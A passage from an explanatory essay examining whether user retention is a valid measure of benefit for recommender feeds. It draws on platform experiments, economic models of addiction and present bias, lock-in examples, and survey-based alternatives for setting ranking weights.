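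The share of successful queries (those that led to a click and a stay of more than 30 seconds) fell immediately by roughly 2–3.5%. Sessions per user rose for the first three days, although not significantly, and then gradually declined. The decline took almost two weeks to become statistically significant. Over the whole experiment, people with the worse algorithm used Bing on an average of 4.500 days, compared with 4.515 for everyone else, a difference of about a third of 1%.

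Many people in the experiment barely noticed the change, because the top three results for their searches often stayed the same. Song and colleagues therefore looked separately at about 5,000 people in each group who had made at least one of roughly 450 queries on which the old algorithm did much worse. They chose people who first made such a query after the third week, so that they could compare behaviour before and after. Among those who got the bad results, daily sessions soon fell by about 5% relative to the comparison group, and by 20% at the lowest point.

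Searches for a site the person already had in mind, such as "facebook", also rose from 42% to 52% of these users' queries. The users seem to have learned that Bing could still handle easy requests, and to have taken harder ones elsewhere or given up on them.

This is the best evidence that quality affects retention. Song and colleagues assigned the algorithms at random, human assessors rated the relevance of the results, and the researchers measured how often people came back. But the overall effect on retention was about a tenth as large as the effect on successful queries, and the researchers found no sign that more people had abandoned Bing altogether. A smaller experiment that measured only retention could easily have missed the harm.

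Search also meets the argument's conditions unusually well. Someone looking for their email knows what they want, can tell within seconds whether they have found it, and can easily switch to another search engine. A person scrolling through a social feed may have no particular goal, and their friends may not be on any other platform.

### Feeds that lost activity before gaining it

Experiments at Facebook and YouTube suggest that people also learn from experience with feeds and notifications, but more slowly. Sigerson and colleagues collect three cases in which the early result was in the wrong direction, including Facebook's test, discussed earlier, of a feed without several quality terms.

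| Change | Early result | Later result |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook sent only relevant notifications | Time spent fell | After a year, time spent was higher than in the control group |
| Facebook removed several quality terms from the ranking | After a month, most measures of activity were higher | After two years, activity was lower |
| YouTube demoted videos it classified as "trashy" or "tabloid-style" | After three weeks, watch time was down 0.5% | By three months, watch time had recovered and risen above the comparison group |

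Defenders of retention have a plausible explanation for all three. Clickbait and trivial notifications get an immediate response but make people less willing to respond later. Someone who has opened ten notifications about an acquaintance liking a stranger's photo may ignore the eleventh, even if it is a birthday party invitation. When the company stops sending trivial notifications, it immediately loses the visits they prompted, but people take months to notice that the remaining notifications are worth opening.

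A related change at Instagram had no such early drawback. Instagram had been choosing notifications by how likely people were to click on them, but many of those people would have opened the app anyway. Its engineers built a model to estimate how much difference each notification makes, and sent those with the largest expected effect. Meta (2022) reports that Instagram sent substantially fewer notifications with no decline in engagement. This shows that Instagram could interrupt people less without losing activity, but it doesn't show that people came back more often.

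When YouTube made the recommendations on its home page more varied, more people watched at least one video a day, and Sigerson and colleagues report that this gain also grew over more than four months. This measure is close to retention, since it counts the people who used YouTube on a given day.

Experience with ranking weights also gives the defenders some support. Participants in Cunningham and colleagues' workshop said that the weights that maximise long-term retention tend to favour behaviours that take effort or show intent. A long comment predicts retention better than a short one, and bookmarking a post or following its author is especially valuable. People do these things when they expect to want something later, which fits the idea that they return for content they value. But keen users do more of these things anyway, and the participants were sharing observations from their own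 platforms, not published experiments.

The public accounts of the three reversals leave out important details. The YouTube figures come from an executive quoted in a 2017 book by the investor John Doerr, and the two-year result at Facebook comes from a 2023 book by the journalist Jeff Horwitz. Neither Cunningham and colleagues nor Sigerson and colleagues say how large the later effects were. The outcomes measured were total watch time, time spent and overall activity, which can all change even if everyone returns on the same number of days.

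Such reversals may also be less common than the published examples suggest. Participants in Sigerson and colleagues' workshop thought that people write about reversals more often because they are interesting. Microsoft's researchers found no experiment in which a significant result in one direction later became significant in the other. In Song and colleagues' study, the early rise in sessions per user wasn't significant, so that metric isn't an exception.

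Even taken at face value, the results support only long-term retention as a measure of benefit. A company that judged Facebook's quality test by the first month of activity could have removed its clickbait filters permanently. The experiments therefore give much less support to next-day retention, which ShareChat measured in its two-week tests.

These experiments also don't establish what companies infer from retention. The experimenters changed the quality of a product and found that use eventually changed in the same direction. A company that fits its weights to retention reasons in reverse, inferring from higher retention that the product improved. But retention can rise because the recommendations improved or because the company put a notification badge on the app's icon, as Pinterest did. The evidence makes long-term retention a better target than clicks, because it can reveal disappointments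 that clicks hide, but it doesn't make retention a measure of benefit.

### When more users would mean better recommendations

The opposite inference is valid in a model that Ma (2024), in *Retention Induced Biases in a Recommendation System with Heterogeneous Users*, uses to study how users join and leave an app. New people join at a constant rate. At the end of each period, each user leaves with probability:

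P(leave) = (1 − q)(1 − e)

Here q is the quality of the recommendations, on a scale from 0 to 1. The variable e stands for everything else that makes a particular person likely to stay, such as their job or personality. The number of users settles where as many people leave as join:

long-run users = new users per period / P(leave)

Suppose 1,000 people join each month, q is 0.6 and e is 0.5. Then 20% of users leave each month, and the app settles at 5,000 users. If better recommendations raise q to 0.7, only 15% leave each month and the app grows to about 6,700 users.

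Ma proves a more general result for an app with two visible groups of users who get recommendations of different quality. In the long run, the total number of users rises if and only if the average quality that users receive rises. Let each new member of group x contribute 1/(1 − e), and call the group's total Kₓ. In the long run, the group has Kₓ/(1 − qₓ) users, where qₓ is the quality its members receive. Averaging quality over everyone gives:

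average quality = [Σ qₓKₓ/(1 − qₓ)] / [Σ Kₓ/(1 − qₓ)] = 1 − K/M

M is the total number of users and K is the sum of the Kₓ. The second step works because q/(1 − q) = 1/(1 − q) − 1. Since K depends only on who joins, average quality can rise only if M rises.

The argument depends on the assumption that the recommendation algorithm affects whether people leave only through q, and that each person's e stays fixed whatever the company does. Suppose a redesign makes the recommendations worse, lowering q from 0.6 to 0.5, but also makes the app harder to give up, raising e from 0.5 to 0.7. The probability of leaving is then 0.5 × 0.3, or 15%. The app grows to about 6,700 users, just as it did when the recommendations improved, so someone who saw only the number of users could not tell the two changes apart.

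The model therefore assumes what a defender of retention needs to show. Ma notes that it does not apply to monopolies whose users will stay regardless, or to closed systems such as a company's internal tools. The model's measure of quality, q, also does not have to track anything that makes a person's life better. Ma suggests that in practice it could be the share of videos people finish, the share of shoppers who buy, or a click-through rate, in which case the dentists' trick would count as raising quality.

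Ma mainly wants to show that short tests can mislead even when the assumptions hold. In one simulation, equal numbers of people join two groups. A new algorithm raises quality from 0.25 to about 0.44 for the group with poor recommendations and lowers it from 0.75 to about 0.70 for the group with good ones. The number of users rises for two periods, stays above its old level until the seventh, and then settles about 3.5% below that level.

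The gain comes quickly because people with poor recommendations had been leaving at a high rate. The loss takes longer to appear because people with good recommendations rarely leave. But there are many more of them, so even a small increase in the rate at which they leave eventually outweighs the gain. A developer who tested the algorithm for one period would see fewer people leaving and launch it.

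### The practical case for retention

A company might accept these problems because retention is easy to measure. Its servers already record every visit, so collecting another day of data costs almost nothing. Surveys take up people's time, and many people ignore them.

Retention also covers everyone in the experiment, including people who have left. Suppose 80 users would give a feed four stars and 20 would give it one, for an average of 3.4. If a change drives those 20 away, the average in an in-app survey will rise to 4, although nobody likes the feed any better. Retention will fall, because the 20 who left are counted with zero days of use.

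Retention is also harder for outsiders to manipulate than engagement. Cunningham and colleagues cite a 2019 analysis of popular Facebook groups and pages for African American, Christian and Native American audiences in the United States. People outside the country, mostly in Kosovo and Macedonia, ran a substantial share of them. They mainly copied posts that had already attracted a lot of engagement. This can bring a page many likes, but the person running it can't easily make millions of people open Facebook more often next month.

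Retention protects a ranking system better against a dishonest publisher than against the platform that runs it, because the platform has more ways to raise retention without improving anything. The company in the earlier example did so by sending everyone a notification every seven days.

A long-term retention target can still give the operator a reason to treat users better. An engineer who wants to remove clickbait can argue that the company will lose some clicks this month but have more active users next year. Executives who care only about revenue might accept that argument, even if they would reject a proposal to make people happier at the company's expense. The commercial argument may be enough for changes like YouTube's demotion of trashy videos. Cases where people disapprove of something but use the product more because of it are harder.

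### Posts that users called "bad for the world"

Facebook ran into such a case when it asked users whether particular posts were good or bad for the world. Cunningham and colleagues cite a 2020 internal analysis which found that posts with very high reach, especially the top 1–2%, were more likely than average to be rated "bad" and less likely to be rated "good". According to press reports that year, Facebook tested demoting posts that users considered bad for the world, then weakened the demotion because the number of sessions fell.

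This is hard to reconcile with the revealed-preference argument. If people return because the feed matches their considered judgement, showing them fewer posts they disapprove of should not make them visit less. Facebook's evidence of what people thought of the posts conflicted with its evidence of how often they came back. Facebook gave more weight to how often they came back when it weakened the demotion.

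A defender could reply that a video someone rates "bad for the world" may still be good for that person to see. For example, someone might give that rating to a video of a politician insulting refugees but be glad to have seen it before an election. If the demotion hid videos like that, people may have visited less because the feed had become less useful to them. The defender could add that giving a disapproving answer takes almost no effort, while every visit takes time that the person could have spent on something else.

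The reply about the survey question is a good one, but it also shows that the argument from revealed preference covers only the person who makes the choice. Suppose a false rumour about a local shopkeeper entertains a thousand readers, who open the app again to see what happens next. The shopkeeper loses customers and may not have an account. Even if retention measured the readers' benefit perfectly, it would leave out the shopkeeper's loss, which is the kind of harm the survey question could detect.

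The fall in sessions might have reversed if Facebook had kept the stronger demotion, as the fall in watch time did at YouTube. Someone who believes that people eventually leave a feed that disappoints them should want to wait to see whether use recovers, especially since Facebook's notification test took up to a year to show a gain. A company that weakens a demotion as soon as sessions fall relies on a much weaker version of the argument, in which even a brief drop in use shows that users are worse off.

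Platforms do not rank posts by engagement alone. In 2021, Facebook stopped using predicted comments and shares to move political posts up the feed, according to a company statement that Cunningham and colleagues quote from the Wall Street Journal. Platforms also demote low-quality posts to satisfy advertisers and regulators, or because their employees think it is right.

Sessions alone could not show whether the original demotion was a mistake, because they would have fallen whether Facebook had hidden posts that people were glad to see or posts that they wished they could ignore.

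## How habit, weak self-control and lock-in raise retention without benefit

The argument from revealed preference rests on "the maintained hypothesis of 100 percent rationality", as Kőszegi and Rabin put it in *Mistakes in Choice-Based Welfare Analysis*. Critics of retention need to show only that some product features bring users back more reliably than they help them, not that users are irrational in general. Such features are enough because a company that fits its weights to retention will find and promote them.

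Habit, poor self-control and lock-in can all raise retention without benefiting users, but each undermines a different part of the argument from revealed preference. A habitual user comes back without deciding to, so what they learned from earlier visits doesn't affect whether they return. Someone with poor self-control decides to return, but against their own considered wishes. Someone who is locked in may be making a sensible decision, but has no better alternative.

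### How past use makes present use more attractive

The standard economic model of addiction comes from Becker and Murphy (1988), in *A Theory of Rational Addiction*. What a person gets out of a product today depends on how much they use it now (c), on everything else they consume (y), and on a stock of past use (S):

utility now = u(y, c, S)

change in S = c − δS

Each use adds to the stock, and a fraction δ of the stock fades in each period. Becker and Murphy call someone potentially addicted if using the product more now leads them to use it more later. This happens when:

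(σ + 2δ) × α_cS > −α_SS

- α_cS is how much a larger stock adds to the appeal of one more unit of use.
- −α_SS is how quickly the effect of each further addition to the stock gets worse for the person.
- σ is the rate at which the person discounts the future.

A larger stock must therefore make further use more appealing, by enough to outweigh the growing future harm. Impatient people become addicted more easily because they give that harm less weight.

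The definition also covers good habits. Becker and Murphy's examples include jogging, religion and music. They call an addiction beneficial if the stock improves the person's life and harmful if the stock worsens it. A harmful stock makes another evening of use more tempting but less enjoyable.

Suppose that one evening on an app creates a habit and one evening off breaks it. These invented numbers show what each kind of evening is worth to one user:

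| | Evening on the app | Evening off |
|---|---|---|
| No habit | 13 | 8 |
| Habit | 6 | 0 |

Before a user forms the habit, the app adds 5 points to her evening. Afterwards it adds 6, so she has more reason to open it. But an evening on the app now gives her only 6 points, while an evening without it used to give her 8.

Becker and Murphy's rational addict foresees this. She stays away because 8 on both evenings is better than 13 tonight and 0 tomorrow, when she would break the habit. If she already had the habit, she would quit at once, because 0 tonight and 8 tomorrow is better than 6 tonight and 0 tomorrow.

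A rational addict who keeps using something has weighed the future harm and still finds it worthwhile. She may be going through a divorce, for example, which makes evenings without it much worse. Becker and Murphy think that many addictions start this way, and that a temporary shock can hook someone permanently. They accept that such a person may be unhappy, but argue that she would be even unhappier without the product.

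Her behaviour is therefore compatible with revealed preference. Her present and future behaviour follow one consistent plan, and if she returns every evening, the app is worth using to her, given her circumstances and her past use. But her hundredth visit shows only that, with the habit she now has, using the app is better for her than going without. It doesn't show that she is better off than if she had never started.

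### When the addict is impatient or inattentive

Gruber and Köszegi, in *Is Addiction “Rational”?* (2001), keep the stock of past use but change how the person weighs the future. Their addict values a plan at:

U₀ + β(dU₁ + d²U₂ + d³U₃ + …)

U₀ is today's utility, U₁ is tomorrow's, and so on. The factor d is ordinary discounting, and β, which is less than 1, is an extra discount on everything after today. This extra discount is called present bias. It makes plans inconsistent, because β stops applying to a day once that day arrives.

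For the same app, with β = 0.5 and no ordinary discounting (d = 1), a user without the habit values "use it tonight, quit tomorrow" at 13 + 0.5 × 0 = 13 and "stay away" at 8 + 0.5 × 8 = 12, so she opens the app. The next evening, quitting is worth 0 + 0.5 × 8 = 4, while using the app one more evening and then quitting is worth 6 + 0.5 × 0 = 6, so she puts off quitting. The values are the same the evening after that, so she puts it off again.

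If she never notices the pattern, she opens the app every night, always meaning to stop the next day, and gets 6 points an evening instead of 8. A rational user with the same payoffs would never open it. The app therefore has perfect retention for the user it harms.

*Addiction and Present-Biased Preferences* concludes that, in realistic settings, self-control problems plausibly cause severe harm only when people are partly unaware of their future self-control problems.

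Smokers are only partly aware of their weak self-control. Gruber and Köszegi cite a survey of American high-school seniors who smoked. Of the 56% who said they would not be smoking five years later, only 31% had quit by then. Yet some smokers deliberately make smoking more unpleasant for themselves. In one study, participants tore up a dollar bill for every cigarette above their daily limit. A rational addict would have no reason to do this, since she already smokes exactly as much as she wants to. Cigarettes are an extreme case, but someone who gives a flatmate the password to their own app blocker is doing much the same thing.

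People can also return without deliberating. Bernheim and Rangel (2004), in *Addiction and Cue-Triggered Decision Processes*, start from the premise that use among addicts is frequently a mistake, because experience has made them sensitive to cues that trigger use. Their earlier paper, *Addiction and Cue-Conditioned Cognitive Processes* (2002), built a theory on the idea that mechanisms such as attention affect behaviour independently of preferences. Their later review, *From neuroscience to public policy* (2005), describes addictive consumption as "sometimes rational, and sometimes a cue-triggered mistake".

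Apps contain many such cues. Anderson and Wood (2023) describe how notifications and the layout of a social media site come to trigger responses automatically in frequent users. According to an article in Stuff, the phone itself can also become a cue for logging on.

A habit can outlast the rewards that created it. In a study of 400 people, *Beyond Active and Passive Social Media Use*, a dissertation about Twitter, tracked users' posts for two weeks. Very frequent posters kept posting regardless of the social rewards they received. The finding is about posting rather than returning to the app, and some of these people may just enjoy writing posts. But if people also open an app regardless of what they find there, the defenders' argument about clickbait fails, because it depends on disappointment affecting whether readers come back.

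In *No, you are not addicted to your digital device*, Anderson and Wood mention a study in which students cut their social media use by putting their phone charger farther away or carrying their phone in a purse instead of a pocket. A defender of revealed preference could fairly reply that the students gave up only the visits that weren't worth the effort of walking across a room. Even so, each of those visits would have counted towards retention as much as any other.

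### Scrolling after the interest has gone

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, compare a platform to a party host who sees that a guest has emptied a bowl of crisps and refills it. The guest may have loved the crisps, or may have hoped someone would take the bowl away. In their model, the platform wants to make users happy but sees only how much they consume.

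Each user in the model has two decision-makers. System 1 is impulsive and reacts to the item in front of it. System 2 looks ahead, and the model treats its preferences as what the person really wants. Four quantities determine what happens:

- v̄ is the average value of an item to system 2 while it is still interested.
- W is the value of what the person could be doing instead, in the time one item takes.
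- q is the probability, after each item, that system 2 still wants more. The paper calls this the content's span.
- p is the probability that an item appeals to system 1, in which case the person moves straight on to the next item without considering whether to leave. The paper calls this moreishness.

A session has two phases. At first, system 2 is interested, and this lasts for 1/(1 − q) items on average. Each item is worth v̄ − W, after subtracting what the person gave up to see it. Once system 2 has had enough, the person would like to leave, but can do so only when an item fails to appeal to system 1. That takes another p/(1 − p) items on average, each of which costs W and gives nothing back. Adding the phases together gives:

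expected session length = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

expected net utility = (v̄ − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

Moreishness makes sessions longer but lowers utility. In the table, only p changes, while v̄ = 3, W = 1 and q = 0.5 stay fixed.

| Moreishness (p) | Items per session | Net utility |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 4 |
| 0.5 | 3 | 3 |
| 0.75 | 5 | 1 |
| 0.8 | 6 | 0 |
| 0.85 | 0 (the person stays away) | 0 |

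As a platform tries increasingly moreish content, sessions triple in length, and then the user quits altogether. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that when only the content's moreishness (p) changes, sessions are always longest at the point where the user gains nothing from visiting.

Sessions can also get longer because the content got better. With no moreishness and a span of 0.8, a session again lasts five items on average, but its net utility is 10 instead of 1. The platform can't use average session length to tell the two cases apart.

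Moreish content isn't always bad, because what appeals to system 1 is often enjoyable for system 2 too. Suppose W and q stay the same, but the value of an item rises with moreishness, so that v̄ = 2 + 2p. Utility then climbs from 2 to a peak of 3 at p = 0.5, and falls to zero at about p = 0.84. A platform that increases session length helps its users up to the peak and harms them after it, but it can't tell from session length alone where the peak is.

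Long sessions can be misleading even when nobody has a self-control problem. People also stay longer when content has a longer span but less value per item, such as a repair tutorial spread over five videos when one would have been enough. Kleinberg and colleagues show that whenever the content that maximises engagement is worse for users than the best available content, it is either more moreish, or longer in span and lower in value. If no content is very moreish and all of it has roughly equal value, maximising engagement comes close to maximising utility.

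### From staying longer to coming back

These results are about how long people stay. In the model, retention is a better sign of benefit, because system 2 decides whether to visit and allows for the time that system 1 will waste. The person therefore visits only when they expect to gain from it.

To see what this means for daily use, suppose the value of a user's alternatives, W, varies evenly from day to day between 0 and 3. On some days she has nothing to do, and on others she has friends to see. She visits when:

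W ≤ v̄ / [1 + p(1 − q)/(1 − p)]

With v̄ = 3 and q = 0.5 as before, the averages are:

| Moreishness (p) | Days with a visit | Items per visit | Items per day | Net utility per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 2 | 2 | 3.0 |
| 0.5 | 67% | 3 | 2 | 2.0 |
| 0.75 | 40% | 5 | 2 | 1.2 |

As content gets more moreish, sessions get longer, total use stays the same and the user visits on fewer days. Of these measures, only the number of days with a visit falls along with her utility. Kleinberg and colleagues similarly suggest that long sessions combined with fewer people choosing to visit may indicate high moreishness. On this model, a company would improve its target by replacing time spent with daily return.

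But the model reaches this conclusion by assuming that users decide deliberately whether to return, which the critics dispute. The paper leaves habit formation to future work. It does consider videos embedded in other platforms, which people come across without choosing to visit. It treats these as forcing the user to start a session before system 2 can refuse.

A notification that someone opens automatically would work the same way. Suppose notifications bring the user in the last row back every day, including the 60% of days when she would have stayed away. On those days she leaves at the first opportunity, but with p = 0.75 she sees four items on average before she can leave, and she loses a net 3.6 points per visit. Her retention rises from 40% to 100%, while her average utility falls from 1.2 to about −1. She now returns as often as the user in the first row, who gains 3 points a day.

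The model also requires users to estimate accurately how much they will get from a visit. If they misjudge themselves, they can return even when the visit will leave them worse off. For example, someone with W = 1 who thinks p is 0.75 when it is really 0.9 expects to gain 1 point from a session of five items, but instead loses 5 points in a session of eleven. Someone who visits often should eventually correct a mistake that large, but the high-school smokers misjudged themselves despite plenty of experience.

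The two-system model therefore explains well why people stay too long. To explain why they come back too often, it must also assume either that something other than deliberation leads them to open the app or that they are too optimistic about when they will stop.

### Staying because the others stay

Even if a user has no habit and perfect self-control, staying shows only that the product is better for them than the alternatives, not how much better. In the model in *The Fault in Our Recommendations* (Besbes, Kanoria and Kumar, 2024), users always pick the option they value most, whether a recommended item or something outside the platform. Most prefer popular content and a few love niche content. When those few are rare enough, a platform that maximises engagement recommends only popular items. An alternative policy first offers one item of each kind, then uses each person's choice to decide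 what to recommend next. In one setting, this policy lowers engagement by 0.12% and raises users' utility by 53%. The niche fans were already using the platform under the first policy, so their gain in utility barely changes engagement.

Lock-in makes this problem worse, because a company can keep people by making the alternatives less attractive. Suppose a photo service is worth 2 points to its customers and a rival is worth 5, but moving an archive of pictures takes 2 points of effort. A customer gets 3 points by moving and 2 by staying, so they leave. If the service removes the button that exports all the pictures at once, moving takes 4 points of effort and leaves the customer with only 1 point, so they stay. Retention rises, and an A/B test could correctly measure the gain, but the service is no better and the customer is a point worse off than if the button had remained.

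The main loss from leaving a messaging app or social network is usually contact with other people, and no single user can reduce that loss. For example, 30 parents with children in the same class might all use app A, which is worth 2 points to each of them on its own merits, while app B is worth 5. On either app, each parent gains half a point for every other parent who is present, and switching takes away 1 point.

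| What a parent does | Points for that parent |
|---|---|
| Stays on A with the other 29 | 2 + 14.5 = 16.5 |
| Moves to B alone | 5 − 1 = 4 |
| Moves to B with everyone else | 5 + 14.5 − 1 = 18.5 |

All 30 parents would be better off on app B, but none gains by moving unless at least 13 others have already moved, so each stays because the rest do. App A could get much worse, falling from 2 points to −10, and still no parent would leave alone.

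Each of these parents is right to prefer A with the class to B without it, because the other parents' messages are a real benefit. None of them is confused or weak-willed. But their staying with A is very weak evidence of whether A itself is good.

Sometimes people use a product they would prefer didn't exist. A student might get nothing from an app full of party photos but miss the invitations if she were the only one without it. She might rate her life at −1 with the app, −6 if she alone quit, and 0 if nobody had it. She opens it every day because −1 is better than −6. If the company makes the app more central to her friends' social lives, and being left out drops to −8, she has more reason to return but is no better off.

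### Saved items and late-night scrolling

A company that fits weights to retention combines all these reasons for returning. Suppose it has two signals, how many items people save and how much they scroll late at night. The numbers in this example are invented.

| One more unit of | Effect on retention | Effect on benefit |
|---|---|---|
| Saved items | +0.2 | +1.0 |
| Late-night scrolling | +0.3 | −0.5 |

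The company measures the effects on retention perfectly and uses them as its weights, 0.2 for saving and 0.3 for late-night scrolling. One team then proposes a change that adds a unit of saving, and another proposes a change that adds a unit of scrolling. The scrolling change scores higher. If the company can launch only one, its users lose half a point of benefit instead of gaining a full point.

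The company might still find evidence that retention is a good target. Suppose it looks back over many changes that shifted the two signals independently and by equally variable amounts. The correlation between a change's effect on retention and its effect on benefit is:

(0.2 × 1.0 − 0.3 × 0.5) / [√(0.2² + 0.3²) × √(1.0² + 0.5²)] = 0.05 / 0.403 ≈ 0.12

This is positive, so changes that raised retention were slightly more likely than not to have helped people. Someone could honestly report that retention and benefit go together.

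The same number measures how much good the company will do by following its weights. Suppose it can shift the signals by any amounts whose squares add up to 1. Retention rises most, by 0.36, when the company raises saved items by 0.55 and scrolling by 0.83. This raises benefit by 0.14. The best change for users would raise saved items by 0.89 and cut scrolling by 0.45, which would raise benefit by 1.12. Following the retention weights achieves about 12% of that gain. The best change for users would also raise retention, but only by 0.04, so a company aiming at retention would not choose it.

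Now suppose late-night scrolling has an effect on retention of 0.5 instead of 0.3, while its harm per unit stays the same. The best step for retention then raises saved items by 0.37 and scrolling by 0.93, and benefit falls by 0.09. Benefit falls whenever scrolling's effect on retention is above 0.4. A retention target is most dangerous when a harmful behaviour is also unusually good at bringing people back, as compulsive use is likely to be.

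### Why more data does not help

The company in the example has already measured the effects on retention perfectly, so more retention data would not move its weights towards 1.0 and −0.5.

Better data can even harm users. Suppose the company has to choose between the saving change and the scrolling change, and doesn't know their true effects on retention. If it tossed a coin, users would gain 0.25 on average. If it instead ran experiments that measured each effect with an independent standard error of 0.1, and launched the change with the higher estimate, it would pick scrolling 76% of the time, and users would lose 0.14 on average. With four times as much data, it would pick scrolling 92% of the time, and users would lose 0.38 on average. With a hundred times as much data, it would practically never pick the saving change, which would have helped them.

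This doesn't always happen. When the company can adjust both signals at once, more precise weights help users on average, by up to the 12% possible with perfect knowledge. More data helps the company pursue its objective more accurately, and whether that benefits users depends on the objective.

Even a study designed to reveal people's reasons for a behaviour can fail to distinguish between them. A rational smoker who hears about next year's tax increase will cut down now, because smoking less today makes it easier to smoke less later. Gruber and Köszegi found that pregnant women in the United States smoked less once their state had announced a tax increase, before it took effect. This rules out the explanation that they ignored the future completely. But present-biased smokers also cut down in advance, and the data weren't precise enough to show whether the women were rational or present-biased.

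If smokers are rational, a government should tax cigarettes only for the harm smoking does to others. Gruber and Köszegi estimate that the best tax is at least a dollar a pack higher if smokers are present-biased, because it should also cover the harm they do to themselves. They think more precise data on how people respond to price changes nearer or further in the future might show which explanation is right. A platform's ordinary records of who came back don't provide an equivalent test.

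### Habits worth having

Defenders of retention can reply that this argument would also count against good habits. Exercising, practising the violin and brushing one's teeth are habits, and most people would like to have more habits like these. If someone opens a language app every morning without thinking about it, the app is useful partly because opening it takes no thought.

Present bias makes the reply stronger. Suppose a first evening of Spanish practice is worth 3 points, an evening off is worth 8, and an evening of practice is worth 12 once it is a habit. Someone with β = 0.5 values starting tonight at 3 + 0.5 × 12 = 9, and starting tomorrow at 8 + 0.5 × 3 = 9.5. They put it off tonight and again tomorrow, for the same reason the user in the earlier example never quit. An app that tempted them into starting would benefit them.

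*Recommendation and Temptation* (Anwar, Dhillon and Schoenebeck, 2025) cites Luis von Ahn, co-founder of the language-learning app Duolingo, who argues for making learning as addictive as social media because it has to compete with the other apps on the phone. He acknowledges a trade-off between how well Duolingo teaches and how well it retains users.

In Anwar and colleagues' own model, people choose the option with the highest score:

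score = λ × enrichment + (1 − λ) × temptation

An option's enrichment is its real value to the person, its temptation is its immediate appeal, and λ is the weight they give to enrichment when choosing. The options include anything they could do off the platform. Recommending only enriching things doesn't work. For example, one of the paper's authors ordered a DVD of *Lawrence of Arabia* and returned it unwatched four months later.

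In an invented example with λ = 0.4, a Spanish lesson has an enrichment of 8 and a temptation of 2, for a score of 4.4. Scrolling through a feed has an enrichment of 2 and a temptation of 7, for a score of 5.0, so the person scrolls. If the app adds a streak counter that raises the lesson's temptation to 4, the lesson's score rises to 5.6, and the person chooses the lesson and learns some Spanish.

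Suppose a gossip app with an enrichment of 1 and a temptation of 6 adds the same counter, and the user's alternative is sleep, with an enrichment of 8 and a temptation of 3. Without the counter, sleep scores 5.0 and the app scores 4.0, so the person sleeps. The counter raises the app's score to 5.2, and the person stays up. Both apps gain a visit, but the first app's user is 6 points better off, while the gossip app's user is 7 points worse off.

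Some habitual visits benefit the user and others don't, so it is a mistake to count them all as successes, as companies do, or all as failures, as some critics do. A company that subtracted every habitual visit from its retention figure would discard Spanish practice along with gossip. But a company that targets retention rewards a streak counter equally in the Spanish app and the gossip app.

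## Surveys as the target, or retention with corrections

A company needs more information or more assumptions to tell a helpful streak counter from a harmful one. It can survey its users and fit the weights to their answers instead of to retention, or it can keep retention as the target and try to correct for visits that don't benefit users.

### What a survey can ask about

A survey question can be about one item, one session, the product as a whole, or the person's life in general.

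| Subject | Example question | Period |
|---|---|---|
| One item | Was this video worth your time? | Minutes |
| One session | Do you regret any of the time you spent here today? | Hours |
| The product | Has this app been good for you since the spring? | Months |
| Life in general | How satisfied are you with your life? How often do you feel lonely? | Weeks to years |

A user's survey answers can differ depending on the period the question covers. A student who scrolls from eleven until one might honestly say that each of 240 half-minute videos was worth half a minute, and still regret the evening. Someone else might enjoy every session on a chess app but notice after three months that she has stopped seeing her friends.

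Platforms already ask some of these questions. YouTube asks people to rate their experience that day, according to *Better Feeds* (Moehring, Cooper and colleagues, 2025), a report by an expert group on recommender systems that the Knight-Georgetown Institute convened. The institute's *Bringing Better Feeds to Life* says that the dating app Hinge surveys users about something that happens outside the app, how their dates went. This is useful for a dating app because someone who finds a partner may delete it, which a retention target would count as a failure.

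Broad questions measure benefit more directly, but their answers are harder to trace to anything the company did. If a woman sees 300 posts a day and reports at the end of the month that she feels lonelier, any of 9,000 posts might have contributed, or none of them. The company can still randomly assign users to two feeds and compare how lonely the two groups feel. Answers about single items can therefore help set the ranking weights, while answers about life in general are mostly useful for the test weights, which the company uses to decide what to launch.

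### From answers to weights

The company first has to choose whom to ask. If it puts the question at the end of randomly chosen sessions, someone who opens the app 30 times a month is ten times as likely to see it as someone who opens it three times. The answers will then describe the typical session rather than the typical user. Surveying a random sample of accounts avoids this.

Keen users are also more likely to respond. The usual correction counts each answer in inverse proportion to the chance of getting it:

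corrected average = Σᵢ (yᵢ/πᵢ) / Σᵢ (1/πᵢ)

Here yᵢ is person i's answer, and πᵢ is the estimated probability that a person like i responds. Suppose an app asks 1,000 regular users and 1,000 occasional users for a rating out of five. The 200 regular users who respond give it 4 on average, and the 50 occasional users who respond give it 3. The plain average is 3.8. The correction counts each regular user's answer five times and each occasional user's answer 20 times, which lowers the average to 3.5. The corrected average is right only if the occasional users who responded resemble those who didn't.

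The company now has answers from a small share of users about a small share of items. Moehring and colleagues explain that platforms use these answers to predict how everyone else would feel about similar items. For example, a model might learn that people who watch a repair video to the end usually call it worth their time.

Finally, the company refits the weights. If the survey question is about single items, the company can choose the weights that bring the score Σ wₖpₖ closest to the predicted answer. If the question is broader, it can run the regression across past experiments with survey answers in place of retention.

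In the earlier example, a unit of late-night scrolling raised retention by 0.3 but lowered benefit by 0.5. If the survey measured benefit accurately, the weight on scrolling would change from 0.3 to −0.5, and the feed would start demoting posts that lead to late-night scrolling instead of promoting them.

A company can use surveys without going this far. It might add the predicted answer to the ranking formula as one more term:

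score = w₁p₁ + … + wₙpₙ + wₛ × P(user would call this worth their time)

If a platform chooses the survey's weight, wₛ, by testing which value brings the most people back, retention is still the target, and the survey has become another short-term metric. Facebook did something similar when it demoted posts that users called "bad for the world", saw sessions fall, and weakened the demotion.

The Knight-Georgetown Institute reports that platforms often survey general sentiment without using the answers to optimise the feed, partly because answers are noisy and frequent questions annoy people. Pinterest goes further and checks new models before launch by asking people whether the recommendations are inspiring and relevant.

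### Why considered judgements might count most

Anyone who fits weights to a survey has to decide which of a person's conflicting wishes to count. A student might want another video at midnight and wish in the morning that they had gone to bed. Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Long-Term User Value* (2025) argues for counting the morning wish. It says that recommender systems should serve people's "deliberative, forward-looking aspirations or preferences", and that engaging people successfully doesn't show that the recommendations have long-term value for them. A company that claims to predict long-term value therefore needs evidence of wishes that users, or a representative sample of them, have expressed.

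The paper treats settings and controls as the best evidence, such as when someone tells an app to stop showing diet videos. Only a fraction of users change these settings, so it also accepts the list of accounts a person follows, survey answers and, failing those, predictions of what other people would have answered. It suggests that a company could also ask small groups of users to discuss at length what the system should do, and apply their conclusions to everyone.

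As a check, the Knight-Georgetown Institute proposes external surveys of regret. If many users regret their time on a platform or report losing control, its design is failing them. An outside surveyor helps because a team that has to raise its own survey score may find easier ways than improving the feed, such as asking the question only after short sessions.

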